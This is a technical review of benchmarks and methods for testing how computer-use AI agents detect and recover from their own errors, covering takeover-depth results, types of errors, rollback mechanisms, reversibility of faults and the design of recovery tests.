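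Under the first description, the benchmark has no error-free control, and the fall in Qwen3-VL-Plus's success rate from 55.1% to 33.5% is the effect of five more steps after the error. Under the second, depth 0 is the error-free control, so the fall also includes the effect of the error itself. Qwen3-VL-Plus would then keep 61% of its error-free success rate (33.5 / 55.1), and GPT 5.1 would keep 48%.

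The scores fit the second description better. Eight agents were tested both here and on ordinary OSWorld tasks with 50 steps, and seven of them did better at depth 0 than from a clean start. Qwen3-VL-Plus, for example, completed 35.2% of the ordinary OSWorld tasks. Higher scores at depth 0 would be odd if depth 0 contained an error, especially since the cases come from tasks that at least one agent had failed. A correct prefix would explain them, since part of the work is already done. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent might easily undo a fresh error and still benefit from the correct steps before it.

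If the second description is right, RoTS-32B's average post-error success of 40.3% includes depth 0, and the average without depth 0 is 37.2%. The awareness scores may be too low, because if they cover all four depths equally, an agent that noticed every error and raised no false alarms would score only 75%.

The two descriptions agree on depths 1 to 5, so those depths are the safest to compare. From depth 1 to depth 5, Qwen3-VL-Plus's success rate fell by 27% and GPT 5.1's fell by 32%.

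### The errors that are hardest to repair

Bu and colleagues sorted the errors into 11 types and averaged the success of five strong agents on each.

| Type of error | Failures with this label | Success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on after the goal was met, or when it was impossible | 13 | 11.1% |
| Changed the wrong file, cells, slide or data | 40 | 12.7% |
| Misunderstood the objective | 23 | 16.7% |
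| Entered or chose a wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Lacked knowledge of the application | 31 | 22.9% |
| Used a wrong shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Chose the right action but missed the target | 105 | 35.2% |
| Did something that had no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Used the wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Typed the wrong text | 21 | 45.4% |

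An action with no effect leaves nothing to undo, so the agent can recover by trying something else. After editing the wrong file, it must recognize that the edit was a mistake even though it succeeded, restore the file, and redo the work in the right one.

The hardest type requires an agent to recognize that a task is already finished. In one case, the task was to stop a website from opening when the browser starts. The recorded agent did this and then kept changing settings. When OpenCUA took over, it removed Bing from the list of search engines. A RoTS model instead returned to the startup settings and confirmed that the website was gone, which avoided further damage.

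The order of the first few rows is uncertain. The rate for carrying on too long is based on 13 failures, so its margin of error is roughly 17 points. The rows also overlap, because experts could give one failure several labels. The counts add up to 518, or about 1.7 labels per failure if there were 304 failures. The broad contrast is more certain, since the 30-point gap between the rates for the wrong file and the wrong button is about twice its margin of error. After recovery training, RoTS-32B improved on every type of failure, but the same three types remained its worst.

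A tester who wants to predict failures in real use also needs to know how common each type is. Hu and colleagues labeled the root causes in their own set of failures, which come from much longer tasks:

| Group | Share of failures | Types within it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | No effect (12.6%), misjudged progress (9.7%), misread state (8.0%), misread detail (5.8%) |
| Stopping | 23.5% | Ran out of steps (12.7%), stopped too early (10.8%) |
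| Planning | 21.2% | Invented data (9.1%), wrong scope (8.1%), misunderstood objective (3.9%) |
| Execution | 19.1% | Wrong control (7.3%), missed target (6.0%), wrong text or parameter (5.8%) |

A wrong scope means the agent worked on the wrong period or set of records. In one case, EvoCUA-32B needed a wage figure from the most recent tax return. The page listed returns for 2024 and 2023, and the agent opened the 2023 return.

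The earlier finding that planning and perception errors make up 57.3% of the failures depends partly on how the team grouped the errors. They count actions with no effect as perception errors. If those counted as execution errors, planning and perception would still be the larger group, but by a smaller margin, with 44.7% of the failures against 31.7% for execution.

### Errors that stay hidden for longer

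*CUA-Recovery*, published in October 2026, tests agents on 2,250 states that Hu and colleagues took from 619 failed runs. The tasks run on a simulated office manager's computer with imitation web services, including email, banking, shopping and taxes. The researchers recorded the correct value at every step of each workflow so that a program could trace each failure to the first wrong action. Ten graduate students labeled the failures and checked the test states.

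The harness gives the agent control 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. As in GUI-RobustEval, experts first repair any other mistakes in the history. This makes the results easier to interpret, but an agent in real use may face several errors at once.

The researchers also tested their checkers by changing intermediate values and rerunning the workflows. In one round of 17,857 changes, the checking programs caught 5,534, a comparison with the correct final outputs and records caught another 6,394, and neither caught the remaining 5,929. The researchers then discarded workflows in which fewer than half of the changes were caught. Missed changes like these may be why the checking programs accepted more recovery runs than the language model judge did.

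In 78.1% of the failures, evidence of the error appeared at least three steps after the root cause. The median delay was 17 steps, more than three times the deepest takeover in GUI-RobustEval.

The measured delay depends on where the count starts. Bang and colleagues use an error detector that counts from the first screen that shows the error, while both of these benchmarks count from the action that caused it. For a typical failure in CUA-Recovery, the two methods would differ by 17 steps.

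Some wrong actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone from the computer. Li (2026) argues in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* that safety methods should deal with harm after it happens as well as prevent it.

### A food order that goes wrong at step 3

One user in CUA-Recovery asks for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. At step 3, Kimi-K3 tries to open his order history and fails. It keeps building on that mistake until step 43, when it reports that the task is complete and the error first becomes evident.

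An agent that takes over right after step 3 can still see the failed attempt. It needs to open the order history and read what the usual order is. An agent that takes over at depth 25 starts after step 28, and its 20 latest screenshots go back only to about step 9. They show apparently normal progress but not the failed attempt. To recover, the agent has to question how the usual order was determined and look it up.

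Hu and colleagues tested ReRail-35B-A3B, a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that they trained on recoveries, on this failure. It took over at step 3, noticed the error and recovered. Step 3 is the easiest point to take over, so we can't tell from this example whether the model would have recovered at depth 25.

Other long failures happen because the agent doesn't act on evidence it can already see. In a trophy-ordering task, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly worked out that it needed ten trophies and reached the final review of the order. From step 40, it clicked the same spot more than 60 times without placing the order, even though the evidence was on the screen the whole time. The agent with the food order, by contrast, needed to look for something that wasn't on the screen.

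### How often agents recovered

Each agent took over states from its own failures, without a warning. The ranges below cover the six takeover depths.

| Agent | Takeover states | Clean start, success in any of 3 runs | Error awareness | After an error, success in any of 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0–7.7% |
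| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0.0–0.9% |

The agents noticed at most 44.0% of the errors at any depth and completed at most 25.5% of the tasks, even with three tries. (The clean-start column comes from the shorter source tasks, so it isn't a control for the last column.)

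Awareness is much lower here than in GUI-RobustEval, where OpenCUA-32B noticed half of the errors. This is partly because Hu and colleagues excluded takeover points after the error became evident in the original run, so the agent has to suspect a problem before the clearest evidence appears. The judge also looks only at the agent's first three thoughts. The scores therefore measure early suspicion and probably understate how often agents eventually notice the error.

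Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of tasks from a clean start but detected only 7.8% to 18.5% of its errors. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% of tasks but detected a larger share of its errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's performance from a clean start doesn't reliably predict how well it detects its errors. The comparison is limited because a strong agent's remaining failures may be subtler than a weak agent's.

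Testing two models on the same states helps separate these explanations. ReRail-35B-A3B took over from Kimi-K3's failures and noticed 25.0% of the errors at depth 0, compared with 13.9% for Kimi-K3. It had the higher rate at four of the six depths, although it completed only 24.5% of tasks from a clean start. On the larger set of EvoCUA-32B's failures, it noticed 37.7% to 49.5% of the errors, compared with 21.8% to 32.7% for EvoCUA-32B. The errors were therefore possible to spot, and at least some of the low awareness comes from the agents themselves.

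### The drop after depth 20

Between depths 20 and 25, the screenshot of the root-cause step drops out of the 20-screenshot history. All four agents that completed any tasks at depth 20 completed fewer at depth 25. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent may see that something is wrong but can no longer see how it began.

| Agent | Success in any of 3 runs, depth 0 | Depth 15 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 |
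|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Success rose for all four agents between depths 15 and 20, so measuring the drop from depth 20 makes it look larger. From depth 15 to depth 25, GPT 5.5 lost only 1.2 points and Kimi-K3 lost 2.7.

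The groups are also tiny. For Claude Opus 4.8, 7.7% matches one success in 13 cases, so its drop to zero may reflect a single task. GPT 5.5 had 69 takeover states across all depths, but no whole number of successes out of 69 or fewer gives 20.1%. Its rates must be based on a different count or some kind of weighting, which makes the benchmark's highest score, 25.5%, difficult to check.

The cases at depth 25 include only errors that were still hidden by then, so comparisons between depths involve different sets of failures. Awareness doesn't follow a clear pattern. From depth 20 to depth 25, it rose by 4.8 points for GPT 5.5 and 8.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, but fell by 3.5 points for Kimi-K3 and 10.9 points for EvoCUA-32B.

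A better test of the explanation would run each depth-25 state from one set of failures twice, once with the usual history and once with the missing screenshot added back. If the screenshot matters, success should be higher with it added. Repeating the test at depth 10, where the screenshot is still in the history, could show whether adding it again helps simply by drawing attention to the error.

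### Noticing an error and repairing it

Recognizing an error helped agents only a little. Hu and colleagues divided each agent's runs by whether it had recognized the error, and used a program to check whether the task was complete. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent had recognized the error and 12.2% when it had not. Every agent did better when it recognized the error, but by at most 6.3 percentage points. Agents often identified a problem but left the damage in place or fixed only some of the consequences.

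By a rough calculation, if every run were aware of the error and succeeded at the aware rate, overall success would rise from about 13% to 15.6%, and most of the failures would remain. The 13% comes from weighting the two success rates by the average awareness score, which is about 22% across all agents and depths. The calculation probably understates the benefit, since some "unaware" runs will have noticed the error later. It also assumes that awareness causes the difference in success, but agents may simply notice the errors that are easier to fix.

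In GUI-RobustEval, agents that noticed more errors generally completed more tasks. But GUI-Owl-7B noticed 5.9% of errors and completed 15.6% of tasks at depth 1 and 10.4% at depth 5, so some of its successes came without any early sign of awareness. These results don't quite support Bu and colleagues' claim that awareness is a prerequisite for recovery. An agent can fix an error without noticing it, for instance by retyping a field it was going to fill in anyway. It can also notice the error after its first thought, which is the only one the judge reads.

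To produce training data, Hu and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B attempt repairs with hints. The first hint identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, a second hint added the evidence that contradicted it, and after eight more failures, a third listed the affected data. If another eight attempts failed, a stronger model tried once. The team's cost estimates allow for 3,350 attempts by the stronger model, so in thousands of cases the smaller model apparently could not finish the task even with hints about what had gone wrong and where.

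### Training on recoveries

Wu and colleagues report that their GUI-Reflection model completed 34.5% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. This figure alone is little evidence of how well the model recovers, because the model may have made fewer mistakes. Even a gain on a recovery test could come from extra practice with the same kind of task. To test whether training on recoveries caused the gain, researchers need a matched control, the same model trained on the same amount of data without the recoveries.

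Hu and colleagues ran this control on their own data. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries and another on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. Both copies then took over from the original model where it had failed.

| Training | Error awareness | Partial credit after an error | Success in any of 3 runs after an error | Clean start, success in any of 3 runs |
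|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Ordinary practice accounts for about half of the gain in partial credit but only a quarter of the gain in awareness, so the model learned to notice errors from the recoveries. The recoveries helped much less with full repair, which rose by less than two points. Completed tasks increased most when the model had a clean start, probably because it caught its own new mistakes early.

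Bu and colleagues held the amount of training data fixed and varied the error corrections in it. With 100,000 examples from people's recorded work and no corrections, a small Qwen model had a post-error success rate of 10.4%. Replacing a tenth of the examples with people correcting their own slips raised the rate to 11.5%. When that tenth was corrections of agents' errors instead, the rate was 19.5%. People who know the goal mostly misclick or mistype, so their corrections give an agent little practice with wrong decisions.

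Allowing longer recoveries in the training examples also helped. In a separate comparison, the model's post-error success was 12.1% without recovery examples, 15.5% with recoveries of at most two steps, 20.7% with up to five steps, and 22.1% with no limit. Training only on immediate corrections, like those in GUI-Reflection, would therefore probably miss much of the benefit.

More recovery practice isn't always better. With the total amount of data held constant, success on OSWorld peaked at 21.4% when a tenth of the examples involved corrections. When the share reached 30%, the model did worse than with none. In one run, a RoTS model had to find large short-sleeved men's shirts discounted by at least 50%. It mistook a page that hadn't fully loaded for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was. CUA-Recovery includes no cases with a correct history,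 and on one reading GUI-RobustEval doesn't either, so neither would penalize an agent for this kind of false alarm.

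## The ways back to an earlier state and when they fail

When the RoTS model went back from a half-loaded shop page, it probably lost only a few steps, since looking through shirts changes nothing in the shop. Going back is less reliable after an action that did change something, and how well it works depends on where the change is stored. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides a website's state into temporary state (the elements on the page, the scroll position and the open tabs) and persistent state (the data on the site's server, the cookies and the browser's local storage). Each way of going back restores only some of this state.

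### The back button and saved addresses

The back button and a saved address both return the agent to an earlier page without changing persistent state. If the agent mistakenly empties a basket containing a lamp and presses back, the browser may show a stored copy of the page that still lists the lamp, although the basket on the server is empty. If the agent has submitted an order form, pressing back may show the form as if it had not been sent, and submitting it again could create a second order.

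Reopening a page by its address usually resets temporary state, so an agent that returns to a form this way may reach the right page but find that the entries it made are gone.

WebRollback (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*) returns to earlier pages by opening saved addresses. When its critic module triggers a rollback, another module selects one step from a list of all the earlier ones. The program then opens the address recorded at that step, so the agent can leave a wrong path of five pages in one move. But if several checkout steps share one address, the address doesn't identify which step to return to.

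The program also cuts the abandoned steps from its recorded trajectory. If one of those steps saved the wrong delivery address, the trajectory no longer shows where the error came from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible changes can make going back much harder or impossible. In their tests on live websites, adding WebRollback raised an agent's task completion rate by 1 to 7 percentage points, but on a sample of 100 tasks the advantage disappeared when agents had only eight steps.

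### Replaying earlier actions

Loading a URL can't bring back an open menu or a half-filled form, so the agent has to repeat the actions that produced it. Some earlier search agents reset the whole environment and replayed every action from the start. This works on a tester's copy of a site, but a live shop can't be reset. If the agent has already added a lamp to the basket, replaying "Add to basket" can add a second one, and the checkout address page it then reaches looks exactly like the one it wanted.

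WebOperator tries to make replay shorter and safer:

1. It finds the nearest checkpoint, a page that looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it.
2. It opens that address in a second tab.
3. It replays the remaining actions there, such as scrolling or filling in a field. Before each one, it checks that the element it is about to use still exists, has the same role, label and value, and has the same surroundings as before.
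4. If everything matches, the agent continues from the rebuilt page. Otherwise it abandons the attempt and the original tab stays as it was.

The second tab protects the original page, but a replayed click that places an order still places a real one on the shop's server. WebOperator therefore also has to recognize actions that change persistent state, which Dihan and colleagues call destructive. Before an action, it treats pressing Enter or clicking a button as potentially destructive unless the button has a harmless-looking label, such as "search". After the action, it checks the browser's network traffic and counts GET requests, which normally only fetch data, as safe and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests as destructive. The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged.

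Once WebOperator confirms a destructive action, backtracking is no longer safe, so it discards all earlier states and restarts its search from the current page. If the agent saves the wrong address, for example, it can't backtrack to the state before the save, but it can still make a forward repair by clicking "Change" and correcting the address.

The network check can flag harmless requests and miss destructive ones. A site might send a POST request just to record a visit, and the agent then gives up its earlier states unnecessarily. If a shop empties the basket when a user follows an ordinary link, the request may be a GET and pass both checks. Dihan and colleagues describe the trial replay as a backup for such misses, but it compares only part of the page, so it won't catch a wrong address that the page doesn't show.

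With GPT-4o, WebOperator backtracked at least once in about 40% of the WebArena tasks it completed. It backtracks to try alternatives it rates more highly as well as to recover from errors, so this figure isn't a rate of error recovery. In a smaller test of 155 tasks, adding the trial replay raised success from 58.7% to 60.0%, a gain of two tasks. On sites that change constantly, every trial may fail, leaving the agent with no way to go back.

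### Going back one step

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) checks every action and goes back one step if the action looks wrong. A rule-based verifier rejects actions that are invalid or leave the page unchanged. A judger model compares the pages before and after the action and decides whether it helped with the task. If either rejects the action, a reflector model writes a replacement to use on the earlier page.

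BacktrackAgent ran on recorded phone pages, so the test can't show whether returning to an earlier page would work in a live app. Returning meant showing the previous recording, which never fails and leaves no app data to repair. One of the two datasets, Mobile3M, contains the real result page for each available action. When the agent saw those pages, checking and revising its actions raised task success by 5.7 points. When it saw only the old page with the intended action marked, the gain was 0.7 points, so the agent needs to see what its action did.

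On Mobile3M, about 195 of every 1,000 actions were wrong. The checks flagged 85 of them, along with 28 correct actions. The reflector fixed 24 of the wrong actions and made 8 of the correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 16. The paper reports that the recovery module corrects 38.9% of the flagged actions, but this appears to include 20 correct actions that stayed correct after revision. Of the flagged actions that were wrong, the reflector fixed 28%.

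Outside recorded data, the rule about unchanged pages could lead the agent to repeat an order that the shop had already accepted.

### Going back several steps with ordinary clicks

Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that an error often becomes visible only later, so their desktop agent, BEAP-Agent, can go back several steps. It follows one path until it gets stuck, then returns to an earlier point that still has untried options. One model plans, a second carries out the actions, and a third, the Tracker, decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, the second model uses its action history to choose ordinary clicks and keystrokes. It keeps trying until the Tracker judges that the agent has reached a valid state, and the system then records the failed path and makes a new plan.

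On OSWorld, the agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks, or about 132 of 369. It reached a valid state in 65.5% of attempts, and an attempt took 2.72 steps on average. The success rate was over 80% in the Chrome tasks.

These figures depend on the Tracker's judgment, which came from GPT-4o looking at the screen. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent does well in Chrome because clearer page changes give it better feedback. These changes may make it easier to return to the right page, but they don't show whether the site's data also returned to its earlier value.

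The effect on completed tasks was much smaller. BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of the tasks with backtracking and 26.3% without it, a difference of about seven tasks, although it backtracked in about 132. The agent may have taken another wrong path after some of those returns, and others may have left damage that the Tracker didn't detect.

Lu and colleagues say that the agent keeps "state snapshots" on a stack but don't describe what a snapshot contains or how the agent restores it. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the records that help its phone agent plan again from checkpoints that can restore the app. The records are the last confirmed screenshot, the page's layout and the chosen action. To recover, the agent first navigates with Back, Close or Home, then restarts the task if that fails. It restores a checkpoint only when the phone emulator provides one.

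On three sets of long tasks, PrecogUI's recovery procedure ran in 12.4% to 18.6% of episodes, and 69.7% to 73.1% of those resumed successfully. Kang and colleagues excluded purchases and message sending from the evaluation, so these rates apply only to reversible tasks.

### Undo inside a program

Undo usually reverses a program's edits one at a time, newest first, so to reverse an old mistake the agent may also have to remove later correct work. Undo also may not change a file that the program has already saved. If an agent saves its report over an existing file, undo can restore the earlier text in the window but not the old file's contents.

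Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found a similar problem in Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. They had a tool make a commit, Git's term for a saved version, and then used the documented command to undo it. For an ordinary commit, this restored everything they measured. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but not the markers that recorded the unfinished merge, so a check of the files alone would have wrongly shown a full recovery.

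The undo command could also remove the wrong commit. If a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the mistake wasn't visible in the folder.

### Reopening a closed dialog or tab

Reopening a dialog brings back its controls, but the agent's entries may be gone. Suppose the agent chooses "Leave with a neighbor" in the shop's delivery dialog, closes the dialog by mistake and opens it again. If the shop saves the choice only when the user clicks "Apply", the agent has to select the option again.

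Waghmare and Sufi tested reopening closed browser tabs that had contained an unsaved draft, either by opening the page's address again or by using the browser's function for restoring a closed tab.

| How the page saved the draft | Address opened again, all three browsers | Closed tab restored, Chromium and Firefox | Closed tab restored, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
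| Session storage, which belongs to one tab | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Local storage, after every edit | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Local storage, first edit only | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, not saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Each cell covers two drafts, tested twice. The researchers controlled Safari through its desktop interface and ran the other browsers without a visible window, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. Still, the table shows why a tester can't classify "closed the tab" as reversible or irreversible without knowing the page and the browser. In the case shown in the row for the first edit, an agent that sees some text return may also wrongly assume that it has the whole draft.

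### Restoring a snapshot

Restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine can return both its files and its running programs to an earlier state, and can undo damage that no screenshot shows. It doesn't undo changes stored elsewhere. If the agent places an order and the harness then restores the machine, the browser may show the review page again while the shop still has the order.

If an agent creates a file and updates a remote database, restoring a saved point has to undo both. *Planarian* (2026) makes this possible by saving the affected state of remote services along with the local files and processes. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

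A restore also has to account for the agent's history. If the harness restores only the machine, the history describes actions that no longer have any effect. If it also deletes those steps from the history, the agent may repeat the same mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the history and the machine together but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. For effects outside the machine, Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to limit what an agent can retry after a restore, such as sending the same payment again.

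Restoring a snapshot can also remove too much. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit, and then tried to remove the agent's change. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A program that restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit left all eight files unchanged. A third program compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It succeeded in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs and made no change in the four where they were on the same line.

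The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database exactly to its original state but also destroyed the new row. A checker that compares the final state with the original would pass this repair.

### Sorting faults before a test

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, label an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, so that users know what a rollback can do. A tester needs a similar classification of the faults in a benchmark, and can get one by asking three questions in order:

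1. Did the wrong action change only temporary state or unsaved edits, or does the program keep an earlier version that the agent can restore without losing later work? If so, the agent can undo the fault from the interface.
2. If not, can the agent correct the result with its own permissions, at a limited cost, before the error has consequences outside its control? If so, the fault needs forward repair.
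3. If neither is possible, the fault is unrecoverable for that agent, even if a person with more authority could fix it.

| Fault | Class | What the checker should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong page or open menu | Undo from the interface | The task is complete |
| Unwanted edit in an unsaved document | Undo from the interface | The edit is gone and later correct edits remain |
| Overwritten file with an earlier version available | Undo from the interface | The old contents are back and nobody's later work is missing |
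| Emptied basket | Forward repair | The right items are in the basket, without duplicates |
| Wrong address saved, order not yet placed | Forward repair | The order goes to the right address |
| Wrong order placed, customer can still cancel | Forward repair | The wrong order is canceled and only one correct order remains |
| Overwritten file with no copy and no way to rebuild it | Unrecoverable | The agent reports the loss and stops |
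| Email with false information sent | Unrecoverable | The agent reports the email and doesn't claim success |

The first two classes belong in post-error success, whichever route the agent takes. The tester should publish a separate score for unrecoverable faults, based on honest reporting and avoiding further damage, because including them in post-error success would lower the rate for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability to recover. For example, an agent that sends a correction after a false email may reduce the harm, but the recipient has still read the first message.

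A mistake's class can change during a run. A shop may allow cancellation only until it packs the order, so the same mistake could need forward repair at takeover depth 5 and be unrecoverable at depth 25. The tester should therefore run the control repair from each takeover state, with the same permissions and browser as the agent.

At least two people should classify the faults independently, because the boundaries between categories are less clear than they look. Waghmare and Sufi compared draft labels for 148 software tools with a reviewer's ratings on a five-level scale, and only 75 matched. The reviewer agreed with just one of the 31 draft labels that called a tool's effects fully restorable. The reviewer, one of the two authors, mostly approved ratings an AI system had suggested, so the comparison doesn't show which labels were right. Many of the disagreements were about whether someone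 outside might already have seen the change and who could reverse it.

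## Checking whether the agent goes back or presses on

An agent may not try to undo a fault even when it could. Bang and colleagues tested this on desktops with ReTRACE, which pushes an agent off a route it can already complete and checks whether it returns to the point where it left. There is less evidence for websites, where a tester mostly has to work from the agents' logs.

### Pushing an agent off a working route

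ReTRACE builds each case from one of the agent's own successful runs:

1. The agent attempts the tasks in OSWorld or in WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. The harness keeps only the successful runs that complete the task again in all three replays.
2. The harness replays the run again but stops partway. The state at that point is the target, to which the agent should later return.
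3. The same model, with a prompt that asks for deliberate mistakes, takes over for one step or five. The prompt tells it to avoid small slips and reach a screen unrelated to the task.
4. The agent takes over again with a limit on its steps, and the harness tests whether it has restored the target.

The recovery distance is the number of disruptive steps. GPT-5.4 got two steps at the shorter distance because it nearly always uses the first to request a screenshot. Bang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-9B, EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, each on at most 120 cases per setting.

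About 64% of the candidate starting points passed the three replays. On OSWorld, only 227 of 1,277 (18%) passed for UI-TARS, compared with 1,921 of 2,733 (70%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the UI-TARS cases come from an unusually repeatable part of its runs.

The disruptions are unlike most real mistakes. The researchers removed cases in which the disrupted screen closely resembled the target, so every remaining error is visible, whereas a real mistake such as a wrong delivery address may not be. They also kept a disrupted state only if it failed the benchmark's checker, but a half-finished task usually fails anyway, so this does little to show that the disruption caused any damage. In many cases the agent may only have to close a window or click the right tab.

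### When a state counts as restored

Let $a_0, \ldots, a_T$ be the actions of the successful run and $s_k$ the target, the state just before action $a_k$. Let $s'$ be the state the agent ends in. The harness carries out the rest of the successful run from there, which leads to a final state

$$F = \mathcal{T}(\ldots \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{T}(s', a_k), a_{k+1}) \ldots, a_T),$$

where $\mathcal{T}(s, a)$ is the state that follows when the computer receives action $a$ in state $s$. The agent has recovered if

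$$\Phi(F) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{SSIM}(o', o_k) \geq 0.99.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the benchmark's checker, which returns 1 for a completed task, and $o'$ and $o_k$ are the screenshots of the agent's state and the target. SSIM is a standard measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

A recovery counts only if the screen looks the same as before the disruption and the remaining correct actions still work. Suppose the agent is on the shop's address page and the disruption opens the returns policy. After the agent tries to return, the harness clicks "Office", "Continue", "Standard delivery", "Continue" and "Place order", and checks whether the lamp goes to the office. If the agent emptied the basket on its way back, the address page might look right but the order would fail. If it left a help window open, the clicks might still work but the screenshots wouldn't match.

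A stricter test would compare every later state with the recording, but Bang and colleagues considered annotating that many states impractical. Their test can therefore miss differences the checker ignores, such as an extra file on the desktop.

The ReTRACE paper compares its test with human judgment on 150 cases in which the test disagreed with an alternative. People agreed with ReTRACE in 82% of its disagreements with a version that skipped the screenshot comparison, and in 63% of those with a version that skipped the replay. They agreed with it in 54% of its disagreements with GPT-5.4 as a judge, which is indistinguishable from chance with 50 cases per comparison. A tester without a replayable environment might therefore do about as well by asking a strong model.

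The human judges agreed with each other 82% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.45. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that $p_e$ was about 0.67, which happens when most cases get the same label. Bang and colleagues call the agreement reliable, but a kappa of 0.45 is usually considered moderate. The judges saw only disputed cases, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

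The judges also had guidelines telling them to compare open menus, selected text and cursor positions with the target. Their verdicts can show whether the test detects a restored state, but not whether restoring it was right.

### What agents do without instructions

In the unprompted condition, the agent keeps its ordinary instructions and sees its whole history, including the disruptive steps. Bang and colleagues report that even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success and that EvoCUA-32B averaged below 1%. An appendix gives the rates on OSWorld for four step limits, averaged over three sets of cases:

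| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The three best agents did worse with more steps, which the scoring could explain. ReTRACE judges the state in which the agent ends, and an agent that nobody told to return has no reason to stop at the target. If Claude closes a stray window with its first action and then does nine useful steps of the task, a user would be pleased, but ReTRACE counts a failure because the screen no longer matches the target. This explanation is simpler than that of Bang and colleagues, who take the result as a sign that extra steps don't cure a weakness in recovery.

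Claude's rate fell by three quarters under a higher limit, which would be very unlikely if the test gave credit for passing through the target at any step. The two-step column is therefore probably the best estimate of how often these agents go back on their own, and it may still be too low.

The test counts everything except an exact return as a failure, including forward repair, so readers can't tell from the unprompted rates how many agents pressed on. A tester who reuses the method could separate the outcomes by saving every state and also recording whether the agent passed through the target at any point and whether it finished the task when left to continue.

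Bang and colleagues also compared the agents' written reasoning with the prompts that asked agents to return. The reasoning of unprompted agents resembled those prompts much less than that of prompted agents, which the researchers interpret as a sign that agents rarely even try to recover. But an agent that has just read a prompt about returning to a goal state will naturally echo its wording, so this is weak evidence about what the unprompted agents tried to do.

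The agent had already completed all of these tasks, so if it fails to go back, the reason can't be that the task was too hard.

### What agents do when told to return

In the instructed condition, a new prompt tells the agent to return to a goal state, shows it a screenshot of that state and asks it to stop once the two match. The researchers varied what else the agent saw:

- the whole history up to the error,
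- the history only up to the target,
- no history at all, or
- a summary of the target and how the agent had reached it, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Across the Linux and Windows tests, agents instructed to restore the target did so an average of 17.86 percentage points more often than unprompted ones. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents can already go back but don't do so during ordinary work.

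The result fits that conclusion, but the instruction lets the agent know that something is wrong and where to go, and gives it a reason to stop there. Removing any one of these could lower the score. To separate the effects, a tester could add one condition that says only "something went wrong earlier" and another that says "stop when you are back on track" without showing the target. In real use, nobody can give the agent a screenshot of the right earlier state unless another program has already found the error.

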